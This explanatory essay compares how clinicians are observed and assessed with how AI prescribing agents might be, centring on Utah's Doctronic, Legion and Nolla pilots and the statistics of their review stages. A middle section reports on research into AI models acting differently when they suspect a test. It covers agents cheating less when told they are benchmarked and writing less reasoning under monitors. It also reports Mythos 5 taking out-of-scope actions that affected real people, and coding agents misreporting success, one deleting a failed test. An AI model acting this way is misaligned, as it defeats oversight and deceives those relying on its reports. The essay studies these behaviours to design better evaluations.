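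Hidden observers need a reason to be on the ward, and they can't stay long. In *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, the observers stood in the corridor with a cover story and left after 15 minutes, because staff tend to clean their hands more often after an observer has been present for about that long. Pan, Tien and colleagues (2013), in *Compliance of Health Care Workers with Hand Hygiene Practices*, used medical students, who have ordinary reasons to be in a hospital.

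According to *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, the effect of an observer depends partly on how easy it is to comply. A surgeon who is being watched can easily clean their hands more often but can't become more skilful, so observation should distort evidence about dispositions, such as whether a resident double-checks a dose, more than evidence about skill.

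### Examinations and inspections

Whole consultations are harder to compare, because a doctor sees different patients every day. In *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?* (1991), Rethans and colleagues had actors present the same complaints to 36 Dutch general practitioners, incognito in the doctors' own practices and openly in an examination. A doctor's total score in the examination barely predicted her score in practice. The two scores were moderately related once the researchers allowed for consultation length, so time pressure may explain part of the difference. A doctor with a full waiting room may skip questions that she would ask in an examination.

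*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined whether inspections affect patient deaths. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, sends inspectors without warning for visits of several days. The study compared older patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Within 30 days, 7.03 percent of the first group and 7.21 percent of the second had died. After adjustment, mortality was 0.12 percentage points lower for patients admitted during inspection weeks (95 percent confidence interval, 0.01 to 0.22), or about one death fewer for every 800 admissions. In major teaching hospitals, it was 0.38 points lower.

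The confidence interval nearly reaches zero, and the study could not show what staff did differently. If the effect is real, staff gave safer care than usual when they knew inspectors were in the building. The hospital could not prepare for the surprise inspection, but everyone knew about it once the inspectors arrived. Hospitals can observe behaviour that is closer to ordinary by sending an assessor whom staff don't recognise.

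### Patients sent by the assessors

An unannounced standardised patient is a healthy person trained to present a particular illness to clinicians who believe they are seeing a real patient. Every clinician gets the same case, so the results can be compared. Clinicians may agree to the visits in advance without knowing when they will happen. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* (Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues, 2020) reports that 59 of 64 clinicians in 22 New Jersey practices volunteered.

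Preparing standardized patients takes weeks. For *Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma*, researchers in southwestern China recruited five local women aged about 25 and had a hospital check that they were healthy. The women trained for about two weeks with a script that Chinese specialists had helped to adapt from an Indian study. They also learned set phrases for refusing invasive procedures, in case a clinician believed the story and wanted to perform one. *Using Unannounced Standardized Patients to Assess the Quality of Tuberculosis Care* describes how researchers in Pakistan avoided professional actors and trained 32 members of the public over two months, then chose 23 of them.

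Clinicians sometimes notice that a patient is an actor. In *Influence of Patients' Requests for Direct-to-Consumer Advertised Antidepressants* (2005), Kravitz and colleagues sent actors on 298 visits to American doctors, who became suspicious in about 13 percent of them. Researchers can ask clinicians afterwards whether they suspected an actor, and analyse the visits where they did separately.

The visits can reveal failures that medical records miss, because a record doesn't show what a doctor failed to ask. In *Contextual Errors and Failures in Individualizing Patient Care* (2010), Weiner and colleagues analysed 399 visits to 111 American doctors. Some actors hinted at circumstances, such as a lost job, that should have changed the treatment. For example, a patient who can't afford his inhaler needs a cheaper drug rather than a stronger one. Doctors planned care without errors in 73 percent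 of straightforward visits, but in only 22 percent of visits where the patient's circumstances mattered, and in 9 percent where the case also had a medical complication.

In rural China, clinicians who saw a standardised patient with diabetes completed on average only five of 29 recommended questions and examinations, according to *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*. When they gave a diagnosis, they correctly identified diabetes 80 percent of the time, but only 34 percent of the treatment plans were correct. Researchers can't tell from these 97 visits alone whether the clinicians didn't know the right treatment or knew it and didn't give it. They would also have to test the clinicians' knowledge.

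The visitor can also assess the clinic where the doctor works. In *Unannounced standardized patients* (2014), Zabar, Hanley and colleagues had visitors rate how safely the medical assistants worked and how easy the clinic was to navigate.

Most of the expense is people's time. Organisers have to recruit, train, schedule and pay the visitors, and each visit uses an appointment that a sick person might have needed. A clinic can therefore arrange only a few visits to each doctor, too few to judge her reliably because performance varies so much from case to case. An AI agent could receive hundreds of invented patients a day at little cost, but it might recognise that they are invented.

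### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Researchers can ask the model whether it is in a test, search its written reasoning for remarks about tests, or look for signs in its internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used the third approach on six models. In every model, a simple classifier reading the internal activity could tell a test prompt from an ordinary one more than 70 percent of the time when given one of each. The information was therefore present in the models, although this doesn't show that they used it.

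The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published its latest results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026). In 96 percent of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

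Anthropic's own system card for Mythos 5.2, the document that reports the model's test results, counts 43 percent of audit conversations as showing awareness of being tested. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains how Anthropic produced this figure. An investigator examined the model's internal activity in each conversation, and a judge scored the evidence of awareness from 1 to 10. Anthropic counted conversations that scored 6 or more, meaning that the awareness seemed to shape a concrete choice. The rates for earlier models were lower, at 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. AISI also counted conversations in which a model only considered that it might be in a test, so its higher figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

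OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.

Models usually mention being tested more often in evaluations than in real use, which makes a high rate in evaluations more concerning. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that models mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples from such evaluations, depending on the group of tests. In real traffic, they did so in 0.018 percent of conversations (about 1 in 5,600). A model that so rarely mistakes real use for a test could, in principle, behave well in tests and differently elsewhere.

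### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A resident may recognise an examiner and still treat the patient as she otherwise would. A model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that how well a model spots tests does not determine whether it acts on that recognition, or how well it can control whether it does. In a study by Sheshadri and colleagues, cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than one percentage point depending on whether they had reason to think they were being observed.

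Models that mention a test also tend to refuse more requests and get higher safety scores, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). This correlation is weak evidence that suspecting a test makes a model refuse, because an obviously dangerous request may cause both. Researchers can get better evidence by changing the model's awareness of the test while keeping the request the same.

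Those experiments have had mixed results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that inserting or removing remarks about testing in models' reasoning changed how often the models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes in models with public weights and found small effects at most. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which describes both studies, also cites evidence that what a model learned about evaluations in training may make it behave more safely in tests even if it never mentions them. Deleting remarks about testing from the model's reasoning would not remove that knowledge.

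The clearest recent result comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) by the blogger peralice, who gave Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts without the line and 7 percent with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 percent. The experiment used one unusual task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

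If the result holds up, a developer can't assume that a model behaves the same whether or not it is watched just because the previous version did. A clinic would have to measure sensitivity to observation again for each configuration, along with accuracy.

Telling a model that it is being monitored can also change how much it reveals. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's bad behaviour are weakening.

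A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse. In nine of 43 runs of an AISI test of hacking skills in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people.

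Hand-hygiene studies can overstate how often nurses clean their hands, because nurses do it more when they think someone is watching. The direction of the error is harder to predict for a prescribing agent that suspects a test. It might be more careful than usual, or it might treat a real patient as fictional and take a risk with her. AISI's investigators therefore recommend taking bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated.

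Anthropic's 43 percent figure also does not show the direction of the effect. cheema complains that the system card gives little or no indication of how, or how much, awareness changed the behaviour of Mythos 5.2. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

### Reading real work

A clinic can avoid artificial tests by assessing the agent on requests from real patients. Observers of hand hygiene have to be present, but someone can read an agent's records weeks later. The agent can't tell which of its renewals a person will read, as long as nothing in its instructions or tools reveals this.

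*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports that coding agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of 8,600 real sessions. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it failed to convert. A prescribing agent could similarly write that it had checked a potassium result when it had not. The clinic's software should therefore keep its own log of the records the agent opens, because the agent's account of its work is part of what the clinic is assessing.

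Real work contains few emergencies. If a reviewer finds no serious error in 300 renewals, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1 percent. When a dangerous case does arrive, a real patient bears the risk. So the clinic also needs test cases of its own.

### Invented patients

For an agent, a covert test case is a request from an invented patient that arrives through the usual channel. It tests the agent's own decision, unlike the planted errors that test a reviewer. The patient might ask for her usual blood-pressure drug and mention in passing that she has started to feel lightheaded. Her file needs a pharmacy history, old test results and perhaps a missed appointment, because an agent that looks her up and finds an empty file may realise she doesn't exist. As with planted errors, the software has to block the prescription, but without telling the agent. If the agent has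 a memory, the clinic should remove the invented patient from it afterwards.

Models seem less likely to suspect a test when it is realistic. AISI used Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing tool, to build a detailed simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test substantially less often in this simulation than in Petri itself. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used simulations of this kind to test whether four models would sabotage safety research, and also examined whether the models could tell the simulations from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, rates of test awareness in simulated deployments were within 2.6 times those in real traffic. These results come mostly from coding and general use, so a clinic would have to check for itself whether models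 can tell its invented patients from real ones.

One way to check whether invented patients are convincing is to compare how often the agent mentions being tested when it deals with them and when it deals with real patients. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that makes this kind of comparison for its safety evaluations. If the agent mentions tests much more often with the invented patients, they are unconvincing. Similar rates don't show that they are convincing because, as the report points out, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

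The clinic could also copy the one-sentence experiment and tell the agent, in half the cases, that it is in a test. If the agent refers more patients to a doctor in that half, its behaviour depends on information about whether it is being observed. Finding no difference is harder to interpret, because an agent that had already identified every invented patient as a test would behave the same with or without the sentence.

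### Reviewed and unreviewed cases

Hospitals measure how observers affect staff by comparing staff who know they are being observed with staff who don't. A clinic can test an agent the same way by randomly choosing which of its renewals a clinician approves in advance. A second clinician later judges the agent's original decisions in both groups without knowing which group each came from. If the agent made fewer errors in the group that needed approval, it was responding to the review.

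This could happen without anyone telling the agent about the review. For example, its prescribing tool might return "awaiting approval" when a clinician must sign and "sent to pharmacy" when nobody will. The messages would then differ between the groups, and an agent with a memory may learn from them which requests a clinician checks. A clinic that wants its evidence from close supervision to apply after supervision relaxes should make the tool return the same message in both cases. But it should first run the comparison with the different messages, because identical ones would hide the agent's sensitivity to review.

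The comparison needs many cases. If the agent made errors in 1 percent of reviewed renewals and 2 percent of unreviewed ones, the clinic would need about 2,300 renewals in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The clinic could need fewer cases if it used invented patients who all require referral. If the agent failed to refer 10 percent of them when a clinician had to approve its decision and 20 percent when nobody did, about 200 in each group would be enough. But the clinic would then be relying on the agent not to recognise that the patients were invented.

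## From full review to sampling in Utah's AI prescribing pilots

In January 2026 an AI system made by Doctronic began processing prescription renewals for patients in Utah. Physicians check each renewal before a pharmacy receives it. If the system does well, they will check renewals after the pharmacy receives them, and later they will check only a sample. Utah is treating an AI agent much as a residency programme treats a trainee, and it has published many of the documents.

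Utah law normally reserves prescribing for licensed clinicians. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a rule for one company for a limited time if the agency responsible for the rule agrees. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although it is titled a draft, all three parties signed it in October 2025.

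### How Doctronic renews a prescription

A patient creates a free account and proves her identity through an outside service. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose. It then checks Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. Next, she answers the AI's questions about what the drug is for, whether it is working, any side effects she has noticed, and her other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. The AI then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a physician.

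The AI may renew only drugs on its formulary, a list of about 190 common medicines. The list excludes controlled substances, and the AI may not start a treatment or change a dose. It must refer patients when their information conflicts, their case is too complex or the drug may be harming them. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can send it to a Doctronic physician.

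Every month, Doctronic reports how many requests the AI accepted and denied, and how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns about. If the company doesn't meet its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. Either side can end the agreement at any time, for any reason, and the ordinary rules then apply to Doctronic again.

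### Which 250 cases?

Under the signed agreement, a physician reviews each AI decision for the first 250 patients before the renewal goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000, a physician still reviews every decision, but afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. They also analyse the escalated cases every quarter and the system's overall performance every year.

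Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) gave a different number in January. Citing Politico, it reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* resolves the conflict. The pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but under a later amendment each medication group now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. The office must still approve the move to phase two.

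The amendment is a clear improvement. Across 190 drugs, 250 cases average fewer than two per drug, and the most popular drugs could have accounted for most of them. Doctronic might then have started renewing blood thinners without prior review, based on evidence mostly about cholesterol tablets. The formulary sorts its drugs into about nine classes. If these are the groups, physicians will review about 2,250 prescriptions before the last group advances, an average of about 12 per drug. This is closer to how medical training works, where residents are entrusted with one activity at a time.

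However, the new rule counts prescriptions, while the signed agreement counted patients. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle says many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. So 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 people.

Sources also differ on how many cases will be reviewed in phase two. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10 percent sample. The signed agreement requires a physician to review every case, and the office lists no amendment that changes this.

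On 5 October 2026, the state's register still listed Doctronic in phase one, according to iatroX's *Doctronic + Utah's AI Prescription Pilot (2026)* (2026), a post on a software company's blog. A physician was still approving every renewal, so Utah had not yet entrusted the AI to work without prior review, which several reporters had expected soon after its launch. The agreement's first term ended later that month, and the office has to decide whether to extend it. The office's FAQ records no decision.

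### Legion and Nolla

Utah signed a second agreement in mid-March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. It allows an AI system from Legion Health to renew maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety. The agreement excludes benzodiazepines, antipsychotics and controlled substances, according to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The AI must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

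In October 2026 the state added three more pilots. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reports that these could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will offer pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health goes further than Doctronic or Legion because its AI diagnoses acne and issues a first prescription.

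Nolla's AI may prescribe only topical treatments, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that review changes after the 100th and 500th patients. The table compares the three pilots, using the current rule for Doctronic's first phase.

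| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common medicines | Renew maintenance psychiatric medicines | Diagnose acne and prescribe skin treatments |
| Review before the prescription goes out | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, by two physicians |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
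| Sampling | 5 to 10 percent a month | Random sample each month | At least 10 percent a month |
| Agreement with physicians | Measured, but the agreement sets no pass mark | Above 98 percent, then above 99 percent | At least 95 percent, with no missed hard stops |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that should always prevent the AI from prescribing. According to the office's FAQ, a company in this kind of pilot can apply to advance only after it has met the standard "across hundreds of cases". The hundredth patient may therefore be the earliest point at which Nolla can leave the first stage, rather than the point at which it advances automatically. After a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians resume reviewing every prescription.

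Nolla began in October with full review. The state's summary of the Legion pilot outlines the pilot's stages but doesn't identify the current one.

### The medical board's objections

In a letter dated 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board advises the state on licensing physicians, and 11 of its 14 members signed the letter. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. They also disputed that renewals are routine. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient each time, and that people who keep refilling a drug without reassessment may stay on a poor treatment for months or years.

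The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician reviewed every refill. They offered to share data with the board and consult it on future proposals. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the office.

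The officials' answer works for phase one, but the purpose of phase one is to find out whether physicians can stop reviewing renewals in advance. In its own letter, the American College of Physicians accepted that physicians were reviewing renewals for now, but objected to the goal of issuing them without a physician's prior approval.

Two weeks after its reply, the state examined one of the critics' main points, that Doctronic does not have to see a patient's medical record. Surescripts can show which drugs a patient collected, but not her latest kidney test or a hospital doctor's decision to stop one of those drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that this missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

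The office still advised against requiring access to records. It argued that ordinary renewals often involve little information too. A covering doctor may work through a queue of requests without studying each patient, and a Utah pharmacist can sometimes give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file. A strict rule would also exclude many people who have no regular doctor, a group that by one estimate includes 22 percent of adults in Utah. The office recommended that Doctronic let each patient choose between sharing her records and having a free video appointment, and ask for a reason if she declines both.

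The comparison with ordinary care is fair, since patients also come to harm when they run out of medicine. The office's other argument is weaker. It says that the formulary already leaves out the drugs for which records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the formulary includes metformin and levothyroxine. In its memorandum, the office mentions kidney tests for metformin and lists thyroid tests among the useful results. It also recommends that patients on the blood thinner apixaban or the diuretic chlorthalidone have laboratory results on file. The office recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and has since removed it.

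Public criticism after the launch led to these changes, even though experts had already reviewed the formulary and removed some riskier drugs. The board complained that nobody had consulted it, and consulting it might have revealed the need for these changes earlier.

A third party also red-teamed the pilot's system, which means it deliberately tried to make the system misbehave. According to a status update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the testers found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely and that hard stops prevented the system from dispensing controlled substances. This offers some reassurance about honest patients, but less about someone who lies to get a drug that is on the list, especially once a physician no longer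 reads the request first.

Academic critics have disagreed about how strongly to object. In the JAMA Health Forum commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026) writes that the barriers to renewing a prescription are real and that the pilot deserves analysis rather than dismissal. But she has also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool without facing the original scrutiny again, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Mello now sits on the state's advisory group for healthcare AI.

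In the New England Journal of Medicine, Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen question whether the pilot is effective and legal, according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*. They also worry about drugs that may need frequent changes, the Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* reports. Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. However, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the US Food and Drug Administration had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

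### The first five months

The state published Doctronic's first results in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28 percent of cases to a physician, who considered 69 percent of those referrals appropriate and the rest overcautious. Across both kinds of decision, physicians agreed with the AI in about 85 percent of cases.

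Too much caution is better than too little in a new system, and the state has said that it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious. Still, a patient who is referred unnecessarily has to wait for a physician and may run out of medicine.

Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure, with at least one of two physicians approving 97 percent of the recommended renewals. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case and usually thought the renewal could go ahead. But the second physician saw only cases the first had not approved, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fair test would also send the second physician a sample of the renewals the first had approved.

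Doctronic's own physicians reviewed a small sample. The state has since begun an independent review. It has also arranged outside evaluators for the newer pilots, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

In its proposal, Doctronic cited a higher figure from its own earlier study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of cases. That study covered a different task and may have defined a match more loosely, so the lower figure in Utah does not mean that the system got worse. But the difference shows why the state was right to collect new evidence on renewals instead of relying on the study.

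About three months into the pilot, the office said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. Disagreements between the AI and physicians ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" on an established risk scale. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, such as patients taking their medicine more regularly.

### What a pass mark can show

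Legion's pass marks are exact enough to test. The first requires more than 98 percent agreement over 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, because five would make the rate exactly 98 percent. The second requires more than 99 percent over the next 1,000 requests, which allows at most nine.

A system can pass or fail by luck, depending on which requests arrive. The true disagreement rate, d, is the rate reviewers would find over a very large number of similar requests. The chance of passing the first stage is the binomial probability of four or fewer disagreements in 250 requests. The table shows this chance for several values of d, assuming that each request is equally likely to cause a disagreement and that one disagreement does not change the chance of another.

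| True disagreement rate | Passes first stage | Passes second stage | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 99 percent | 97 percent | 96 percent |
| 1 percent | 89 percent | 46 percent | 41 percent |
| 2 percent | 44 percent | Under 1 percent | Under 1 percent |
| 3 percent | 13 percent | Almost never | Almost never |

The first stage is fairly lenient. A system with a true disagreement rate of 2 percent, which does not meet the standard, would pass the first stage 44 percent of the time. It would almost certainly fail the second stage, but only after its prescriptions had gone out. Physicians would disagree with the system on about 20 of the 1,000 requests in that stage.

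Nolla's standard is looser. If the state applied it to exactly 100 patients, it would allow five disagreements, and a system with a true disagreement rate of 8 percent would have an 18 percent chance of passing. That risk is arguably acceptable, because most mistakes with an acne cream do less harm than a mistake with a psychiatric drug.

Doctronic would probably not pass Legion's first stage with its published figures. With 91 percent agreement it would have practically no chance, and even with 97 percent it would pass only 13 percent of the time. The office has more discretion with Doctronic, because the signed agreement lists the agreement rate as a benchmark but sets no minimum. The office can therefore weigh how serious the disagreements were, as a competency committee might, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a promotion was justified.

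A very high pass mark can also cause trouble. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two physicians judging the same renewal agree 91 percent of the time, an AI as good as either of them would almost never exceed 98 percent agreement. Legion may exceed that figure because its formulary is narrow and its cases are simpler, or because its reviewers approve whatever they see. The state would need an independent check on the reviewers to know which explanation is right.

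### Rare errors and the rule of three

Some errors matter even if they are very rare. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals. The chance that none occurs in the first 250 is 0.999 to the power of 250, or 78 percent. Over the first 1,250 renewals, which cover the first two stages, the chance is still 29 percent.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every dangerous mistake. If they recognise only half, there is a 54 percent chance that they will notice none across 1,250 renewals.

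Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the true error rate could be when a sample contains no errors. If the error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit on p, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is the value that makes this chance 5 percent. For large n, that value is about 3/n.

After 250 cases without a dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent. It could be as high as 0.24 percent after 1,250 such cases, and 3 percent after Nolla's first 100 patients. For a service that handles 10,000 renewals a month, a rate of 0.24 percent would mean 24 dangerous errors every month. To show the rate is below one in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 cases without a dangerous error.

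The relevant number of cases can be much smaller than the total. Nolla's AI must not miss any hard stops, a sensible rule because it focuses on the failures most likely to hurt someone. But if only ten of its first 100 patients have a condition that should trigger a hard stop, only those ten test whether the AI meets the rule. The rule of three is too rough for so few cases, but by the exact calculation, a system that misses 26 percent of such patients would still have a 5 percent chance of catching all ten. Testing the AI on invented patients who all have such a condition would provide far more evidence without putting anyone at risk.

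Reviewing 250 cases is still useful for stopping a bad system early. A system that frequently makes serious mistakes will probably reveal them within the first few dozen renewals, while a physician can still prevent harm. But this first phase cannot establish that a system is safe enough for hundreds of thousands of renewals.

### What agreement leaves out

Legion's pass marks count every disagreement equally, so a system that overlooks mania in four patients and gets everything else right would pass, while one would fail if physicians objected to five harmless choices about the length of a renewal. The state could set a separate limit for serious errors, as it has partly done for Nolla. It would not need a new method, because it already has Doctronic's disagreements rated for risk.

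The risk ratings also miss some mistakes, because they cover only cases in which someone disagreed. If the AI and the physician make the same mistake, it counts as an agreement and nobody rates it.

The design of the Doctronic pilot makes such shared mistakes likely. Physicians judged whether each renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient's kidneys have begun to fail and she does not know it, the AI cannot learn this from her answers or from Surescripts. The reviewing physician, who sees the same information, may well approve the renewal. The 9 percent of cases in which physicians asked for more information may therefore be the most useful part of the results. A reviewer with access to the patient's full record would judge the rest better.

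Some harm also takes time to appear. A diuretic can slowly disturb the balance of salts in a patient's blood, and she may feel well when the AI renews her prescription. Having a physician review the decision a week later will not help if the physician reads the same answers the AI used. The state would have to find out what happened to the patient over the following months.

Doctronic has to report the adverse outcomes it learns of, but it may never learn of many others. A patient who faints at home may go to an emergency department where nobody knows that an AI renewed her prescription. The absence of serious reports after three months is therefore weak evidence of safety, although a large and obvious problem would probably have been noticed. Linking the renewals to the hospital and pharmacy records of patients who consent would be more informative.

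The state argues for the pilot on the grounds that the AI may be no worse than ordinary renewals and could reach people who would otherwise go without. The agreement rate cannot test this argument either. The state would have to compare Doctronic's patients with similar patients who renew through a clinic, and count how many in each group run out of medicine or end up in hospital. If clinics renew prescriptions as hastily as the memorandum suggests, the AI might well do better than they do, even with an agreement rate of 91 percent.

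### If the system changes during the test

In its proposal, which is part of the signed agreement, Doctronic promises "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols" and regular updates to the system's clinical guidelines and safety settings. The company therefore told the state from the start that the system would change.

No clause in the agreement restarts physician review after such a change, defines a version of the system, or requires Doctronic to announce a new one. The company must follow its proposal, but the proposal includes continual improvement, so a retrained model appears to fall within the terms. The office could still ask about changes in the monthly reports, and it can order a return to full review.

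The state's summary of the Legion agreement does not mention restarting full review after a model change. Nolla's physicians return to full review after a serious incident, so if an update makes the system worse, full review may not resume until a patient has been harmed. However, the state's slides for the medical board list oversight across a model's lifecycle, including checks for drift, as one of several ideas for long-term regulation.

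After the first results, Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it did so after 200 of the 250 reviewed prescriptions in one medication group, only the last 50 would come from the new version. If all 250 were free of dangerous errors, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the dangerous error rate of 1.2 percent for an unchanged system, but about 6 percent for the new version on its own.

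The tuning would be meant to change how the system handles some of the earlier cases, which would make them less useful as evidence about the new version. The overcautious referrals made up about 9 percent of all requests, and a more permissive system would begin to approve requests like these. The old version classed them as doubtful, so its record of good approvals is little evidence of how the new version will handle them. The office could require a physician to approve at least these renewals in advance after each update, even in a medication group that has already reached phase two.

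## Renewing certification after people or systems change

Utah's agreement with Doctronic has no clause that restarts physician review when the company changes its system. Doctors do face further checks after they qualify. Most of these happen on a fixed schedule because doctors usually change slowly, but a doctor returning after a long absence from practice may first have to work under supervision again.

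### Checking doctors every few years

Since December 2012, doctors in the United Kingdom have had to revalidate, normally every five years, to keep their licence to practise. Once a year, an appraiser discusses a doctor's work with her, using records of her training, her attempts to improve care, serious incidents and complaints. At least once in five years, she must also collect feedback from patients and colleagues. She does not sit an examination. A senior doctor called the responsible officer then makes a recommendation to the General Medical Council, the national regulator, which makes the decision. The officer can recommend renewal, ask for more time because evidence is missing, or report that the doctor is not taking part.

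American states renew medical licences more often, but generally ask for little more than a fee and some hours of continuing education. The specialty boards run the more demanding check. ABIM, the internal medicine board, issued lifetime certificates until 1990, when it began issuing ones that expire after ten years. Doctors can keep their certification by passing another examination or, since 2022, by answering 30 questions every three months. The law doesn't require certification, but many hospitals and insurers do.

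British appraisers see complaints and colleagues' opinions, while American boards mainly test knowledge. Both kinds of evidence can help predict problems in later practice, so each country could learn from the other.

### Does care get worse with experience?

*The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 62 evaluations of how doctors' performance varied with their age or years in practice. In 32, more experienced doctors did worse on every measure, and in another 13 they did worse on some measures and no differently on the rest. Only two evaluations found that more experienced doctors did better on at least one measure and worse on none.

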